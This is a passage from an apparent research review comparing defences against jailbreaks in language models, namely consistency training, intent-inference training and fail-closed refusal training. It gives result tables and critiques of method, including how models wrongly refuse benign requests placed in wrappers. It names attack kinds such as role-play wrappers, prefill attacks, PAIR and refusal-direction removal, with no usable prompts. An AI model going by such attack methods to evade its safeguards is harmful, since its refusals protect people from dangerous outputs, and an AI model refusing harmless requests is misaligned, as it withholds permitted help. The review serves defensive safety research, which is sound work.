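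| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 36.2% (27.2–46.2) | 94% (86.7–97.4) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | BCT | 0.0% (0.0–3.9) | 0.0% (0.0–4.4) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OPCT | 1.1% (0.2–5.8) | 0.0% (0.0–4.4) |

The paper's main text gives lower success rates for the adaptive attacker against BCT, about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B. OPCT did better on both Qwen models under either set of figures. The fixed attacks test new requests but not new kinds of attack, and the adaptive attacker started from examples of the same kind. The adaptive attacker's higher success rates against BCT may also come from its 40 attempts per request, compared with one for the fixed attacks.

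The perfect result for GPT-OSS after BCT means little, because training had badly damaged the model. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8% after BCT, but was 88.4% after OPCT. OPCT also did serious damage in one case, where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on maths. The comparison also favours OPCT because BCT used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain some of the damage it did.

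Han and colleagues write that their method "does not introduce new knowledge", since the training target comes from the original model's behaviour on the plain prompt. The target adds no new knowledge, but the model could still learn to associate role-play with refusal. Testing harmless requests in the same role-play wrappers would reveal this, but they report no such results.

### Consistency in different parts of the network

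*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two methods. MLPCT matches states inside the feed-forward networks, and AttCT matches attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers trained small sets of added parameters in five models, using pairs in which the model refused the plain prompt and answered at least one attacked version. The table gives attack success rates on 100 ClearHarm requests.

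| Model | Before | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 61% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 51% | 50% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 27% | 36% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6% | 8% | 11% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 34% | 36% | 30% |

With 100 requests, the margin of error on each rate is up to about 10 points. AttCT clearly helped both Gemma models and clearly harmed Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B had refused nearly everything before training, so it had little room to improve, but that does not explain why it got worse. Matching the attention pattern for a plain prompt evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

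BCT had no clear effect, although Irpan and colleagues found that it cut attack success on Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%. A shortage of training pairs probably does not fully explain the difference, because Han and colleagues used only 100. The training may have been too weak, or the tests may have differed, since the paper does not clearly describe the attacks used on the test requests. It also reports average jailbreak results for ACT but states elsewhere that ACT was not tested on jailbreaks, so those averages are best ignored.

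Gautam and colleagues used BCT to teach Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The training conversations were about ordinary requests and maths puzzles, so they could hardly have taught the model which requests are harmful. One table shows that the model refused 87% of ClearHarm requests after training, up from 49%. That increase would be good evidence that the model already knew which requests were harmful, but another table gives 87% as the attack success rate, which would mean that the model complied with most of them.

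The choice of method can matter for prefill attacks. A prefill leaves the prompt's hidden states and attention patterns unchanged, so methods that match those states or patterns have nothing to correct. A version of BCT that compares output probabilities along the prefill removed the extra compliance caused by prefills, which had been 52 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 36 points in Gemma 3 27B. This version also included training on example refusals, so its success did not come from consistency training alone.

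### Does attention to the wrapper cause compliance?

Gautam and colleagues originally suspected that jailbreaks work by drawing the attention of the request's tokens towards the jailbreak wrapper, an effect they call wrapper leakage. They tested this on AdvBench requests that Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B refused in plain form. They put each request in several wrappers and compared runs where the model complied to runs where it did not.

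The wrappers caused large shifts in attention away from the request, but the shifts were about the same size whether or not the model complied. Their size therefore did not predict compliance.

The researchers then sampled 100 responses to the same attacked prompt from each of three models. Attention within the prompt is the same in every run, so it cannot explain why some responses complied and others refused. In Llama and Gemma 3 12B, probes on the first few tokens of the response predicted the outcome well. Some of this accuracy may come from words the model had already written, such as the start of an apology.

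Adjusting the attention of selected heads, or scaling their outputs up or down, had weak and inconsistent effects on compliance. Completely removing the outputs of selected heads reduced compliance much more and kept responses to benign prompts close to normal. Some heads therefore help cause compliance, but the amount of attention on the wrapper does not explain how. These tests also do not explain why AttCT worked on the Gemma models.

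### Training models to infer intent

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state what a user wants before answering. They took 100 pairs of plain and attacked requests from WildJailbreak. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, received both versions and generated an explanation of how the attacked prompt concealed the plain request, followed by a safe answer. The model in training received only the attacked prompt and learned to generate both the explanation and the answer. It also learned to state the intent of harmless instructions. For the two open models, the training data contained five times as many harmless instructions as attacked prompts.

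Without an attack, none of the models complied with the 100 test requests from JailbreakBench. The following table gives attack success rates for the two open models. The control used ordinary safety training on plain harmful requests. The paper has no confidence intervals, so the brackets show 95% intervals calculated from the 100 requests.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | Control | Intent training | Qwen2.5-7B before | Control | Intent training |
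|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | 88% | 98% | 19% (13–28) | 99% | 100% | 22% (15–31) |
| Nested fiction | 49% | 37% | 0% (0–4) | 63% | 5% | 6% (3–12) |
| Adaptive template and suffix | 90% | 92% | 7% (3–14) | 99% | 94% | 49% (39–59) |
| Prefill | 41% | 23% | 3% (1–8) | 56% | 61% | 3% (1–8) |

These attacks differ from the ones in the training data, so they test generalisation better than the fixed attacks in the on-policy study. The control shows that more practice at refusing plain requests does little against PAIR or the adaptive attack. But the control lacked both attacked prompts and stated intent, so it can't show whether stating the intent matters. Training a model to give safe answers to the same attacked prompts without stating the intent would be a fairer comparison. The rates count only responses with the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so they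 miss partly harmful answers.

Because DeepSeek-V3 supplied the explanations and answers, successful training alone is weaker evidence than in consistency training that the models already had the relevant knowledge. In a more informative follow-up test, Yeo and colleagues took PAIR prompts that had fully succeeded on the original models and added the intents that the trained models had inferred. The original GPT-4.1 mini then resisted almost all of them, and the original Llama resisted many more than before, but Qwen improved less. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama could therefore usually resist without further training when the harmful aim was explicit, which suggests that they had failed to recognise it in the rewritten prompts. However, the added text may also have acted as a warning.

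Intent training reduced mistaken refusals of XSTest prompts in Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. However, XSTest prompts contain alarming words but no jailbreak wrappers. The harmless training instructions had no attacked versions either, so a model could have learned to infer harmful intent whenever it saw a wrapper.

### Building several refusal pathways

Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction can disable most of a model's refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls such a system "fail-open" because it defaults to answering when one part fails. Several refusal directions offer little protection if suppressing one is enough to make the model comply.

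Their remedy trains a model to refuse in new ways while its old ways are disabled. In each round, they:

1. search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing;
2. remove this direction and all those from earlier rounds from the hidden states, at every layer and token;
3. train the model to refuse harmful prompts under these conditions, while keeping its responses to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

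If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span all the directions found so far, the removal step is

h′ = h − QQᵀh.

For example, if the first two rounds found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 2, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5), so the model can base its refusal only on the third number. After several rounds, an attack would have to suppress several directions at once.

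The method uses the original model's refusals of 5,000 harmful prompts. It resembles consistency training, except that the researchers disturb the hidden states instead of adding an attack to the prompt, so the refusal training included none of the six kinds of jailbreak used in the tests. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, a reduction of 90% to 97% from the original models. If the method works as intended, it increases refusal robustness without new judgements about which requests to refuse.

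The models still complied with 88.5% of benign prompts on average. But those prompts came from XSTest and Alpaca, the same collections that supplied the harmless training prompts, and none were in jailbreak wrappers. The average therefore may not reveal a tendency to refuse benign prompts when they are in wrappers.

### Copying mistakes on plain prompts

Consistency training treats the response to the plain prompt as correct. If researchers trained the model in the earlier invented example on all 200 pairs and achieved perfect consistency, it would refuse the same 180 requests with and without an attack. The resilience gap would be zero, but the model would still answer 20 harmful requests. It used to refuse five of these under attack, so training would have made it less safe on them.

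Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by keeping only pairs with a safe response to the plain prompt. This filtering stops the model from learning unsafe responses, but it also leaves the model with no examples of refusing the harmful requests it wrongly answers. Methods such as HARC that use labelled harmful prompts can correct these mistakes, but they depend on outside judgements about harm.

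The same problem affects harmless requests. If a model wrongly refuses a plain question about medication, consistency training would teach it to also refuse that question when it appears in a story. Researchers need to check the model's responses to plain harmless requests before using them as training targets.

### Tests that separate harm from wrappers

Irpan and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used jailbreak pairs in which every wrapper contained a harmful request. A model could fit this data perfectly by refusing anything in a wrapper, and testing it on new harmful requests in familiar wrappers would not reveal this shortcut.

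A better experiment would hold out whole kinds of attack. Researchers could train on role-play and added suffixes, for instance, then test on verse, encodings, requests disguised as code and an adaptive attacker that starts without role-play examples. They should repeat the experiment with different kinds held out, since one kind may happen to resemble the training attacks. The experiment would also put the harmful requests and their benign counterparts in the same wrappers, both familiar and new, as in the two-by-two design.

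The explanations of successful training predict different results:

| Test after training | Existing refusals extend to attacks | Model learns to refuse new requests | Model rejects wrappers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that it used to answer | Still answers | Refuses more | Still answers |
| Attacked requests from hazards left out of training | Refuses more | Little change | Refuses more |
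| Benign requests in familiar wrappers | Answers | Answers | Refuses more |
| Harmful requests in new kinds of attack | Refuses more | May refuse more | Little change |

Researchers should train one version of the model without wrapped benign prompts and another with them. The second version's training targets would be the model's own helpful answers to the plain benign requests. If attack success stays low in the second version and it answers wrapped benign requests normally, it is probably responding to the harm in the request. If attack success is sharply higher than in the first version, the first version probably depended on recognising wrappers.

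These tests need more than the 105 harmless, jailbreak-like prompts that Irpan and colleagues used. With that many, the margin of error on Gemini's result after BCT was about 9 points either way. With 400 independent prompts and an answer rate near 90%, it would be about 3 points.
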